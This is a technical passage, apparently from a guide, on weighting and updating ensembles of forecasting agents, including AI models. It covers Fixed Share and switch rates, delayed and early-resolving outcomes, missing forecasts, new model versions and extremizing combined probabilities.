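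In the same example, each switch adds about 4.4 to the bound. A new leader that is better by 0.05 per question makes up for that in 88 questions, but one that is better by 0.01 takes 440, and by then it may have been overtaken. These are worst-case figures, and the actual extra loss can be lower. For the two agents at the start of this section, the bound with the best α is 3.8, while the extra loss was at most 3.0 at α = 1% and 2.5 at α = 0.1%. Still, tracking is much more useful for catching an agent that has become a lot worse than for following small changes at the top.

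The linear pool has a guarantee of this kind only at η = ½, where the bound for three switches is 59. Like exponential weighting, Fixed Share has the weakness that it follows single agents, while the best mixture may be better than any of them. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves a version of the bound that compares the ensemble with a changing set of weights. An operator can get this bound by adding the sharing step to exponentiated gradient.

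### Other ways to forget

Discounting is simpler than Fixed Share. Each time a question resolves, the operator multiplies every past loss by a factor γ slightly below 1, then sets the weights from the discounted totals. With γ = 0.98, a result counts half as much after 34 questions, which is its half-life. In the opening example, A's lead would level off at 2.5 instead of growing to 10, and B would catch up about 34 questions after the change. If the old leader has been ahead for a long time, the new one takes one half-life to catch up, however large the lead was.

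A sliding window gives full weight to the last W results and ignores older ones, so B catches up after W/2 questions. Weights can jump when an old surprise drops out of the window, even if nothing notable has happened since. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tests a window of 50 on five classifiers over 1,000 rounds. When the data changed abruptly at the halfway point, weight moved quickly from a classifier that had got worse to two that still performed well.

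A short memory contains few questions, which is a problem for both methods. Suppose the per-question difference between two agents' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples. With γ = 0.98, a real lead of 0.01 adds up to a discounted lead of 0.5, but luck alone moves the discounted difference by about 0.75. For the lead to be twice as large as the noise, the half-life has to be about 310 questions, which is more than Metaculus scored in spring 2026. A lead of 0.05 needs a half-life of only about 12 questions. An operator therefore has to choose a γ that follows large changes quickly or one that follows small changes slowly, and a small lead that lasts for one season is practically impossible to detect.

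#### Agents that return to form

Fixed Share gives a former leader no more of the shared weight than an agent that never performed well. In the simplest form of mixing past posteriors, a method by Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth, the operator distributes that weight in proportion to each agent's average weight so far. In an ensemble of 20, an agent that led for half the record would receive about half the shared weight, roughly ten times what Fixed Share would give it.

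The guarantees show less benefit from memory when the ensemble is small. Suppose the lead switches ten times in 400 questions, always between the same two of 20 agents. The bound for Fixed Share is 39.6. The best bound for a memory method before Robinson and Herbster's paper is 49.7, because it counts the timing of each switch twice, once for the agent that drops out and once for the agent that comes back. Robinson and Herbster avoid the double counting the first time an agent takes the lead, and prove a bound that is better than Fixed Share's under mild assumptions about the number of agents. Their example has 500,000 agents and 40 switches. Memory avoids a search through the whole list at every switch, which helps less with 20 agents because a list that short is quick to search.

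AI agents probably regain the lead mainly when the mix of questions changes. A superseded model is unlikely to become the best again, but an agent that is good at economic data will look better each time a batch of economic questions resolves. If the operator knows the question type in advance, keeping separate weights for each type is more direct than waiting for the change to show up in the scores, although each set of weights is then based on fewer questions.

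#### Guarantees for every interval

Adaptive regret takes the worst stretch of questions and compares the ensemble with the best single agent on that stretch. A rule with low adaptive regret can't hide a bad month behind a good year. Fixed Share already has this property, because every agent enters every stretch with a weight of at least α/(N − 1). Its regret on any τ questions in a row is therefore at most

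[ln((N − 1)/α) + (τ − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] / η

With 20 agents, α = 1% and η = 2, the limit is 4.0 for a stretch of 50 questions and 5.8 for a stretch of 400, or 0.080 and 0.014 per question. The guarantee is therefore too loose to be of much use for a single month with few questions.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that adaptive, discounted and tracking regret are special cases of a more general quantity, and that a single analysis of Fixed Share covers all three. The best settings still depend on the length of the period that matters. "Strongly adaptive" methods are designed to do well over periods of every length at once, usually by running copies of a rule started at different times. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), which mainly uses Fixed Share, suggests that such methods may give sharper guarantees when the best setting changes over time.

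#### Gradual drift

Counting switches describes slow change poorly. If the best weights move from all on A to all on B in 400 tiny steps, the count is 400. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead add up how far the best weights move, so the whole drift counts as one full switch and a move from 50/50 to 30/70 counts as a fifth of one. The operator then plans for a total amount of movement, often called a budget, instead of a number of switches.

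*Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) uses the same measure and proves a lower limit on worst-case regret that grows with the square root of the total movement plus one. It also gives a rule that matches this limit without knowing the number of questions or the size of the losses in advance. The results show how regret grows with drift, but they are too pessimistic to predict an ensemble's performance because they allow for losses without the useful curvature of the Brier score.

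Lu and Zhang give a bound that is tighter when losses change little from one round to the next, so it suits forecasts of a quantity that varies smoothly. On yes/no questions, losses can jump even when skill drifts slowly. An agent that always forecasts 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 when the answer is yes and 0.81 when it is no, with no change in its ability.

### Tests under changing conditions

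The clearest real example of an abrupt change is in electricity demand. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, demand fell and its weekday pattern started to look like Saturday's. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested 12 forecasting models and a weighted combination of them. The utility EDF, where all three authors work, mainly uses a type of model that adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other factors. This model's average error is usually around 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown.

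The table shows the root mean squared error in megawatts for some of the models and for the combination, before the lockdown, in its first month and in the following weeks.

| Forecast | 1 Sept to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Standard model, recent data weighted more | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Kalman filter, normal settings | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
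| Kalman filter, told the date of the break | n/a | 1,902 | 854 |
| "Every day is Saturday" | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

(A Kalman filter re-estimates a model's coefficients after each new observation.)

In the first month, the combination's error was 14% lower than that of the best single model. Without the Saturday model, the least accurate of the 12, the combination did worse than the best single model. The Saturday model predicted too little demand and the others predicted too much, so their errors partly cancelled. Weights based on accuracy alone would have left that model out, just as they would have undervalued agent J in the earlier example.

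The study is weaker evidence for automatic reweighting. Obst and colleagues added six of the 12 models at the start of the lockdown and gave each of them a weight of 1/12, so they moved half the total weight by hand on the day of the break. They designed the Saturday model after seeing how demand had changed. They also don't report an equal-weight average, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from combining the models. The updates used ML-Poly, a rule that sets a separate learning rate for each model from its past performance, so the study isn't a direct test of Fixed Share. Demand data also arrive every half hour, while an ensemble of AI agents may wait weeks for an outcome.

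A larger test of Fixed Share uses hard-drive failure records from Backblaze, a cloud storage company. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) combines forecasts of how many drives of each model will fail in a coming quarter or year. In the quarterly test, every setting with a switch rate of at least 1/T beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 units of total log loss. Using a separate set of weights for each drive model increased the gain to between 1,725 and 1,886 units. Picking the best forecaster for each drive model in hindsight would have gained only 519 units.

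Those ranges are narrow because updating the weights made little difference. They cover every switch rate from 1/T upwards, including 1, which in this version of Fixed Share keeps the weights permanently equal. Updating can therefore explain at most 26 of the 420 units in one test and 161 of the 1,886 in the other. Combining the forecasts accounts for the rest, which is more than 90% in both tests.

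*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* also finds little difference between updating rules. Its combination, which used Hedge, reduced squared error by an average of 13.4% across 36 pairings of datasets and models. Replacing Hedge with Fixed Share changed the result by 0.05 percentage points. Fixed Share can help only if the best forecaster changes after the weights have become concentrated, and many records are too short or too stable for that to happen.

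There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that compares fixed weights on language-model forecasts with weights updated as questions resolve. Peng and colleagues have the closest data, but they fitted their weights only once.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) lets the weights on language models vary from question to question. Each model places a wager along with its forecast, and the wagers serve as the weights. A small network learns to set the wager based on the model's internal activations. The method matched centrally trained aggregation methods on several question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark. It adapts to each question's content, but the experiments don't test what happens when the best model changes. It also needs access to the models' internals, which most commercial providers don't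 offer.

The case for tracking the best agent in an AI ensemble rests on theory, tests in other fields, and evidence that rankings of AI agents change. The theory, at least, carries over to AI agents. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses Fixed Share to forecast inflation because the method doesn't require the data to keep behaving the same way, which is just as useful when the agents are language models.

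### Choosing the switch rate

The natural starting value for α is the expected number of lead changes divided by the number of questions. If the best agent changes about once a season and a season has 300 scored questions, α should be about 0.3%. An operator who is unsure should err low, because too high an α adds to the ensemble's loss on every question, while too low an α adds to it mainly after a switch. With three switches in 400 questions and 20 agents, the best α is 0.75% and the bound is 14.7. The bound rises to 16.5 at α = 0.1%, but to 30.2 at α = 10%.

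*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes several ways to avoid choosing α. The simplest is to lower it over time, using roughly 1/t on question t. This raises the bound in the same example from 14.7 to about 18.5. It suits a contest where the best forecaster eventually stops changing, but an ensemble that runs for years will keep facing new models, and by question 1,000 the switch rate would be only 0.1%. Koolen and de Rooij warn that the extra loss can be substantial when there are many switches.

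The alternative is to learn α from the record. Paul Volf and Frans Willems' switching method averages over all possible switch rates and updates that average as switches occur. For 400 questions, it adds at most about 1.8 to the bound for the best α. Claire Monteleoni and Tommi Jaakkola get nearly the same guarantee with less computation. They run copies of Fixed Share at about √T well-chosen rates, or 20 for 400 questions.

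A cruder version is enough for most operators. They can run six copies, with α at 0, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and treat the copies' forecasts as six agents under exponential weighting. With the Brier score, η = 2 and the substitution step at both levels, the ensemble's total loss is at most (ln 6)/2, or about 0.9, more than the best copy's. Adding the equal-weight forecast as a seventh agent, as in the previous section, raises this bound to about 1.0.

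### Choosing the learning rate

The two learning rates that have guarantees for the Brier score are η = ½ and η = 2. The weights react faster at η = 2, but they also react more to luck. If two equally good agents have score differences with a standard deviation of 0.15, and α = 1%, then by a rough calculation one of them will have more than 75% of the weight about 37% of the time at η = 2, just by chance. Without any noise, a real lead of 0.01 would give the better agent only 71% of the weight. An operator who sees a weight of 75% therefore can't tell whether it reflects skill.

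At η = ½, one of these two agents gets more than 75% of the weight by luck less than 1% of the time. In the opening example, B would still draw level after about 30 questions, compared with 18 at η = 2, but its weight would then settle at about 74% instead of 90%. The lower rate is better when agents are close in accuracy, as they usually are after the weak ones have gone. A higher rate makes sense if the operator expects sudden failures that worsen an agent's score by 0.05 or more per question.

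### Signs of bad settings

Weights that respond to noise swing widely and then swing back, often after a single surprising outcome. The operator can check for this by shuffling the resolved questions into a random order, keeping related questions together, and running the rule again. Shuffling removes any real change over time but keeps the luck in individual outcomes. If the weights swing about as much in the shuffled record as in the real one, the swings are probably noise, and the operator should lower η.

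If the weights adapt too slowly, one agent keeps nearly all the weight even when its recent scores are worse than its rivals'. A simple check is to compare the agents' average Brier scores over the last 100 or 200 questions with their current weights. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, an agent that has led by 0.05 over 100 shared questions is more than three standard errors ahead. If its weight is still close to the minimum, α or η is too low. The same lead over 20 questions is only 1.5 standard errors, so a low weight is not a concern.

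Both settings can look fine in a calm period and still fail in a crisis. In the lockdown study, giving the Kalman filter the date of the break let it change its coefficients much more on that day, which reduced its error in the first month by 19%. Operators of AI ensembles often know such dates too, because providers announce new models and builders know when they changed a prompt.

On such a date, the operator can raise α for a single update. In the earlier example with 20 agents, setting α to 50% once, on the day of the change, cuts B's wait from about 45 questions to about 26. When only one agent has changed, redistributing part of that agent's weight is enough.

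Some agents also learn from resolved questions, for example by keeping notes on past mistakes. After a change in the world, those notes may mislead them. Koolen and van Erven illustrate the problem with artificial data in ten segments, where forecasters that learned only from the current segment had far smaller losses than forecasters that learned from everything. Their efficient solution needs a mathematical description of how each forecaster learns, which nobody has for a language model that keeps notes. An operator can instead start a second copy of the agent with empty notes on the date of the change, and weight the two by their track records.

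## Late outcomes, missing forecasts and new models

The update rules so far assume that every agent answers every question and that each question resolves before the next forecast. In practice, a question can stay open while the agents forecast a hundred others, agents crash or skip questions, and providers release new models with no track record.

### Outcomes that arrive late

In 2002, Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich showed that if the agents always make D further forecasts before an outcome arrives, an operator can run D + 1 separate copies of the update rule, which take turns. With D = 2, the first copy sets the weights for questions 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second for questions 2, 5 and 8, and the third for questions 3, 6 and 9. The outcome of question 1 arrives before question 4, so the first copy can use it to update the weights in time, and the same is true for the other copies.

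Each of the D + 1 copies handles T/(D + 1) of the T questions. If the rule's regret without delay is at most f(T) over T questions, the copies' total regret is at most (D + 1) × f(T/(D + 1)). The table gives this bound for 20 agents and 400 questions.

| Delay D, in questions | Brier score, substitution step | Any convex loss from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 16 | 81 |
| 30 | 46 | 136 |
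| 100 | 151 | 246 |

A bound that doesn't grow with T is multiplied by D + 1, and a bound that grows with √T is multiplied by √(D + 1). This penalty is unavoidable in the worst case, because the same losses can repeat for D + 1 questions before the operator sees any of them.

D is measured in questions, not days. An operator who asks 300 questions over 90 days, each taking 30 days to resolve, has about 100 open at any time. The Brier bound is then 151 over the 300 questions, or 0.50 per question. This guarantee is useless, because always answering 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25 per question.

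Real questions also take different lengths of time to resolve. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the method to this case. The operator gives each new question to any copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of questions open at once. A question that takes ten years occupies only one copy. If delays are random and independent with a mean of 30 questions, the expected peak number of open questions over a run of 400 is at most about 70.

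Delay increases regret much less when losses follow a stable random pattern. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes a similar contrast for problems where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose.

An operator's situation is usually closer to the milder case, where a single copy that updates whenever an outcome arrives does better than many copies that split the questions between them. In the previous section's opening example, where the better agent changes halfway through 400 questions, Fixed Share with a switch rate of 1% lost 3.0 more than following whichever agent was better at the time. If every outcome arrives 30 questions late, a single copy's weights lag by 30 questions, and the extra loss rises to 4.8. With 31 copies,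 each copy sees only about 13 questions, and the extra loss is about 10, no better than with equal weights.

### Climate forecasts with few, late outcomes

In *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021) tested this on forecasts of temperature and rainfall in the western United States, made three to six weeks ahead. They combined six models, starting over each year. Each year had only 26 forecast dates, and the outcomes of two or three forecasts were always still unknown.

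The comparison covers several update rules, including a version of AdaHedge adapted to delayed outcomes. Another rule, DORM+, has no learning rate to set and weights each model by how far the ensemble's past losses exceed that model's. The table shows the average root mean squared error from 2011 to 2020 (lower is better).

| Task | Best single model | Worst single model | DORM+ | AdaHedge with delay |
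|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, weeks 3–4 | 21.97 | 23.34 | 21.68 | 21.73 |
| Rainfall, weeks 5–6 | 21.99 | 23.26 | 21.84 | 21.87 |
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 2.253 | 2.508 | 2.247 | 2.273 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 2.270 | 2.569 | 2.303 | 2.316 |

DORM+ beat the best model on three of the four tasks, by 0.3% to 1.4%, and was 1.5% worse on the fourth. That is a good result because the operator wouldn't have known in advance which model would be best.

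A single copy of DORM+ also beat separate copies on all four tasks. For temperature in weeks 5–6, where the separate copies were four used in rotation, the error was 2.303 with one copy and 2.315 with four. Each of the four received only six or seven outcomes a year.

The main comparison has no equal-weight average, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed. One very cautious setting barely moved the weights, so they stayed close to equal. Flaspohler and colleagues compared settings in detail for temperature in weeks 3–4, where this setting did moderately worse than the best model. AdaHedge had both the best and the worst individual years, because it reacted strongly after very few outcomes.

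The researchers also filled in the missing outcomes with guesses, which they call hints. The simplest hint, that each missing result will resemble the latest known one, did better than any alternative they tried. Accurate hints remove much of the penalty for delay, and inaccurate ones leave the worst-case growth rate unchanged. An operator of AI agents could use scores against a reference forecast as hints.

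### Questions that resolve early

Updating the weights as each outcome arrives creates a bias when questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These questions can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. The first outcomes are therefore mostly yes, which favours agents that give high probabilities.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within a year. Each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over the year. Agent A correctly forecasts 0.2 every time, and agent B forecasts 0.4. After three months, about five events have happened and no other question has resolved. B's Brier score on each of the five is 0.36, compared with 0.64 for A, so B's total loss is 1.4 lower. Exponential weighting at η = 2 would give B 94% of the weight. By the end of the year, 20 events have happened and 80 have not, and A's total loss is 16, compared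 with 20 for B.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) demonstrates the bias by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows their exact probabilities. The forecaster appeared to underestimate those probabilities at every check until all the deadlines had passed.

The bias also appears in real data. Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus, of which 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of yes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. An ensemble whose questions mostly opened recently could have a much larger share of early outcomes, and so a larger bias.

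The remedy is to hold back an early outcome until the question's deadline, then update on it along with the others, but this lengthens the delay. Lehmann prefers to collect forecasts for several dates, for example the probability that the event happens by the end of March, June, September and December. At the end of March, the operator can score every agent on every question, whether or not the event has happened. The four forecasts are closely related, so they shouldn't count as four independent questions.

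The same problem affects tests on old questions. Suppose a test in 2025 uses only resolved questions, and one of them, from 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent with this information can work out that the answer is no, because a yes was impossible before 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early, and that the test date gave away the answer to at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

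### Agents that miss questions

When an agent gives no forecast for a question, the operator has to decide what to do with its weight. The standard method, sleeping experts, treats the absent agent as if it had matched the ensemble's forecast.

Suppose agents A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C is offline. The operator rescales the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. If A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.6, the linear pool gives 0.7875. The event happens, and under log loss with η = 1 the operator multiplies A's original weight by 0.9, B's by 0.6 and C's by the pool's 0.7875. After normalization, the weights are 0.571, 0.229 and 0.200, so C's weight is unchanged and some of B's has moved to A.

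Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, note that under log loss an absent agent's weight never changes. With the Brier score and a linear pool at η = ½, the weight stays the same or rises slightly. The regret bound still holds, but only over the questions an agent answered. With 20 agents, the Brier score, η = 2 and the substitution step, the ensemble's total loss on those questions is at most 1.5 higher than the agent's.

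Giving the absent agent the average loss of the agents that answered would penalize it for being absent, because a pool's loss is usually lower than its members' average loss. In the example, C's weight would fall to 0.197. The penalty builds up over a long outage. If the agents' disagreement averages 0.01 on the Brier scale, 100 missed questions at η = 2 leave the absent agent with about a seventh of the relative weight it would have kept as a sleeping expert.

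Skipping the update for the absent agent is far worse, because it amounts to giving that agent a perfect score. If the others average a Brier score of 0.15, missing 20 questions raises an agent's weight relative to theirs by a factor of about 400. Operators should check their code for this mistake.

The sleeping-experts method protects an absent agent's record, but it doesn't determine which of the others should take over its weight. In the earlier example, the best weights were 31% each for the near-duplicates G and H, and 37% for the more independent J. If H goes offline, rescaling gives G 46% and J 54%. The best weights for those two are 62% and 38%, because G's forecasts contain most of the information in H's. Rescaling raises the error variance from 0.81 to 0.84.

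The method in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) learns such substitutions from data. For each agent that might be missing, it stores a correction to the other agents' weights and updates that correction after each outcome. Vitali and Pinson tested the method on nine models that forecast the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms a day ahead, removing forecasts at random. The table shows the loss for the median forecast (lower is better).

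| Forecasts | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4 |
| Combination, none missing | 77.9 |
| Combination, 25% missing | 79.2 |
| Combination, 50% missing | 81.1 |
| Combination, 75% missing | 85.9 |

Even with half the forecasts missing at random, the combination beat the best single model. Random gaps are easier to handle than a provider outage, which removes every agent on that provider's models at once, possibly for days. Vitali and Pinson leave long and correlated outages to future work. They compared their method with filling in a missing agent's average or latest forecast, but not with plain rescaling, the simplest method, so its benefit over rescaling is unknown.

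Their market also pays forecasters partly by long-term score, which does penalize absence by counting a missed session as a score of zero. With the settings in the wind test, a forecaster that misses 30 daily sessions loses 28% of its long-term score. That may be sensible for payments, where the buyer wants reliable attendance, but it would be a poor way to set weights, because an outage doesn't show that an agent forecasts badly.

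### Starting weights for new agents

GrowingHedge, Mourtada and Maillard's version of exponential weighting for ensembles that keep adding agents, is based on treating a new agent as one that has been asleep since the ensemble began. If all agents have equal prior weights, the ensemble's regret against any agent since it joined is at most (ln M)/η, where M is the number of agents that have ever joined. At η = 2, growing from 20 agents to 40 raises this bound only from 1.5 to 1.8.

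More generally, regret against an agent that enters with weight w is at most ln(1/w)/η from then on. Making room for it multiplies every other weight by 1 − w, which adds ln(1/(1 − w))/η to the bound against each existing agent. The table compares several entry rules for a 21st agent at η = 2. It assumes the newcomer has a predecessor, such as the same agent on an older model, with 20% of the weight.

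| Entry rule | Starting weight | Regret bound against the newcomer | Added to the bound for existing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 4.8% | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Fixed Share's minimum, α = 1% | 0.05% | 3.8 | under 0.001 |
| Half the predecessor's weight | 10% | 1.2 | 0.35 for the predecessor, 0 for others |
| All the predecessor's weight | 20% | 0.8 | 0 for others, but the predecessor is gone |
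| Trial of 50 questions, then equal share | 0, then 4.8% | 1.5 plus losses during the trial | 0.02 |

By these figures, giving a new agent an equal share of the weight does almost no harm to the existing agents, while a much smaller starting weight can waste a good newcomer's forecasts.

*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) uses the smallest starting weight in the table. Its version of Fixed Share adds a new model at regular intervals, trains it only on recent data, and gives it a weight of α divided by the number of agents. With α = 1% and 21 agents, a new model that beats all the others by 0.05 per question would need about 50 questions to catch up with an established leader, compared with just under 30 if it started with an equal share.

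Shalizi and colleagues tried the method on 252 quarters of US economic growth, adding a simple model every four years. The ensemble did slightly worse than a more complex model that had the unfair advantage of using later observations to smooth the data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single series, and they do not settle the best starting weight.

Inheritance works well when the new agent closely resembles its predecessor. Splitting the predecessor's weight between them is safer than transferring all of it, because the predecessor may turn out to be better. But if the predecessor has only 2% of the weight, half of it is 1%, and it would be better to give the newcomer an equal share of the total weight. Mourtada and Maillard cite earlier work on "branching experts", where each agent can split into several that later diverge, but their own methods don't require a newcomer to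 have a predecessor.

A trial period can detect broken agents but can't rank good ones. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, 50 questions are enough to detect an agent that is 0.10 worse than the ensemble per question, but not one that is 0.01 worse. If the newcomer is 0.05 better than the ensemble per question, leaving it out for 50 questions gives up a total improvement of 2.5, which is more than the regret bound for an equal share.

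Trials also take time. The operator who asks 300 questions in 90 days would need 15 days to ask 50 trial questions and another 30 for them to resolve. It is usually better to test a new agent briefly for crashes and absurd forecasts, then give it an equal share of the weight. The operator should keep the trial scores and count them in the agent's weight when the agent joins.

An operator who expects many new agents can give each entry date a fixed prior share and divide it among the agents that join that day. This also limits what a provider can gain by entering one model under many names. Mourtada and Maillard show that if these shares shrink in proportion to 1/t, the bound hardly depends on how many agents join later. But for a single newcomer at question 200 of 400, the bound is 3.6, compared with 1.8 for equal shares in an ensemble that grows to 40. The extra protection is worthwhile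 only if the number of agents could grow very large.

#### When newcomers take the lead

A change of leader is easier to track when it happens on a known date, such as the day a new model joins. Suppose an ensemble of 20 agents adds three more over 400 questions, and each takes the lead as soon as it joins. GrowingHedge's bound against that sequence of leaders is 6.1, compared with 14.7 for Fixed Share with three switches among 20 agents.

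The lower bound doesn't apply if a newcomer takes the lead only later, or if an older agent regains it. For those cases, Mourtada and Maillard add a sharing step that falls as 1/t. This adds 3.0 to the bound over 400 questions, plus a further amount for each switch to an agent that was already in the ensemble. For a switch at question 200, that amount is 2.6.

Retiring an agent is simpler. The operator removes it and rescales the other weights, as if it had permanently stopped forecasting. If the ensemble contains a near-duplicate of the agent, most of its weight should go to the duplicate, for the same reason that G should stand in for H.

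### What a record is worth after a model changes

Paleka and colleagues report that the vast majority of providers version their models so that the trained parameters stay fixed after release. System prompts, the standing instructions a provider adds, can still change. An operator should therefore request a specific dated version where possible, and treat each new version as a new agent with a predecessor.

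How much of the old record still counts depends on how much a change of version typically affects accuracy. Let σ be the standard deviation of the agent's score difference per question, and let s be the typical size of the change in its true average score. After n questions, the old average estimates the new version's average with a variance of σ²/n + s². The old record is therefore worth as much as

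n / (1 + n s²/σ²)

questions answered by the new version. The table shows the result for σ = 0.15.

| Typical change s | After 100 questions | After 300 questions | After 1,000 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 90 | 225 | 474 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 129 | 184 | 225 |
| 0.02 | 36 | 47 | 53 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If version changes typically move the Brier score by 0.02, even a very long record is worth no more than 56 new questions, and a record of 300 questions is worth about 47. The operator can shrink the agent's accumulated lead or deficit in the same proportion. An agent that was 3.0 ahead of the ensemble after 300 questions would keep 47/300 of that lead, or about 0.5. The formula assumes that changes are as likely to hurt as to help. If new versions usually improve the agent, the operator can add the average improvement.

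The operator has to estimate s from past changes, ideally by running the old and new versions on the same questions for a while. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, but the operator can detect them without outcomes. To do this, the operator can run each agent every week on a fixed set of questions, with frozen search results, and check whether its probabilities have shifted by more than their usual random variation.

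### When scores cost money

In most forecasting, one outcome is enough to score every agent that answered the question. Scores are scarce when a person has to research each outcome, or when the operator runs only some agents on each question to save money.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which a system sends each of T prompts to one of K language models but can check the quality of the answers only m times. If each check scores all the models on a prompt, regret grows roughly as T/√m, so checking a quarter as many prompts doubles it. If each check scores only the model that answered, the bound on regret is √K times as large, or about 4.5 times with 20 models.

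The system can also check earlier prompts. It picks the ones that add the most information, which tend to be unlike those it has already checked. The table compares the total regret of this method with that of checking the current prompt at regular intervals, over 60,000 prompts with six models.

| Checks | All models scored, chosen prompts | All models scored, current prompt | One model scored, chosen prompts | One model scored, current prompt |
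|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Choosing prompts carefully made little difference when each check scored all six models, and was slightly worse with 1,000 checks. It cut regret by about a quarter when each check scored one model and there were at least 5,000 checks.

Scoring all the models on the same prompts mattered much more. Checking all six models on 1,000 prompts produced 6,000 scores and a regret of 673. Scoring one model at a time led to more than twice that regret, even with 20,000 scores. An operator with a limited budget should therefore run every agent on the same subset of questions rather than a few agents on each question.

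If some agents cost more to score than others, Wei and colleagues suggest making the time between checks of each agent proportional to its cost. Their method picks one model per prompt instead of combining forecasts, and the tests used fixed benchmarks, so the exact figures won't apply to an ensemble whose agents change.

The operator must also choose which outcomes to research without looking at how the questions seem to be turning out. If the operator researched only events that made the news, most of the outcomes found would be events that happened, which would favour agents that give high probabilities, as early outcomes do.

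## Calibrating and extremizing the combined forecast

Even a well-weighted ensemble can be miscalibrated. When calibrated agents disagree, their average is underconfident, so events it puts at 70% tend to happen more often than that. Extremizing corrects this by moving the combined probability away from 50%. How far to move it depends on how much information the agents share and whether each agent is calibrated. If the agents are overconfident, extremizing can make the forecast worse.

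### Why averages are underconfident

Suppose half of the events in some category happen, and agents K and L each follow a different indicator. Each indicator is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each agent forecasts 0.7 when its indicator points to yes and 0.3 when it points to no, so both are perfectly calibrated.

| Forecasts | Share of questions | Average | How often the event happens |
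|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.7 | 29% | 0.70 | 84% |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 42% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.3 | 29% | 0.30 | 16% |

Two independent indicators that agree are stronger evidence than one, but the average stays at 0.70. An equal-weight log-odds pool gives the same three probabilities, so it has the same problem here.

If the averages were the true probabilities, the ensemble's expected Brier score would be the mean of p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.227. Its actual expected score is better, at 0.193. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated yes/no forecasts is underconfident in general. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the gap between the two scores as twice the expected disagreement. K and L's disagreement is 0.04 on 42% of the questions, which averages to 0.017 overall, so the gap is 0.034.

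The ambiguity decomposition explains the factor of two. The pool's Brier score is lower than the agents' average Brier score by their disagreement, and p̄(1 − p̄) is higher than their average p(1 − p) by the same amount. If the agents are calibrated, those two averages are equal in expectation, so the pool's Brier score is on average lower than p̄(1 − p̄) by twice the disagreement.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) traces the underconfidence of combined forecasts to two causes. One is that the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so random errors pull an average towards 0.5. If three agents should all forecast 0.95 but random errors make them give 0.81, 0.95 and 0.99, the mean is 0.92. The median and the log-odds average are both still 0.95.

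The other cause is that forecasters allow for information they lack. K is right to stop at 0.7 because it lacks L's indicator, but the operator has both forecasts and can go above 0.7. This cause affects the mean, the median and the log-odds average alike. Baron and colleagues show that one formula can approximately correct for both causes, with different settings for the mean and the median. In principle, using the median can also help distinguish the causes.

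### How far to extremize

The usual formula multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a and converts the result back to a probability. If p is the pooled probability, the extremized one is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

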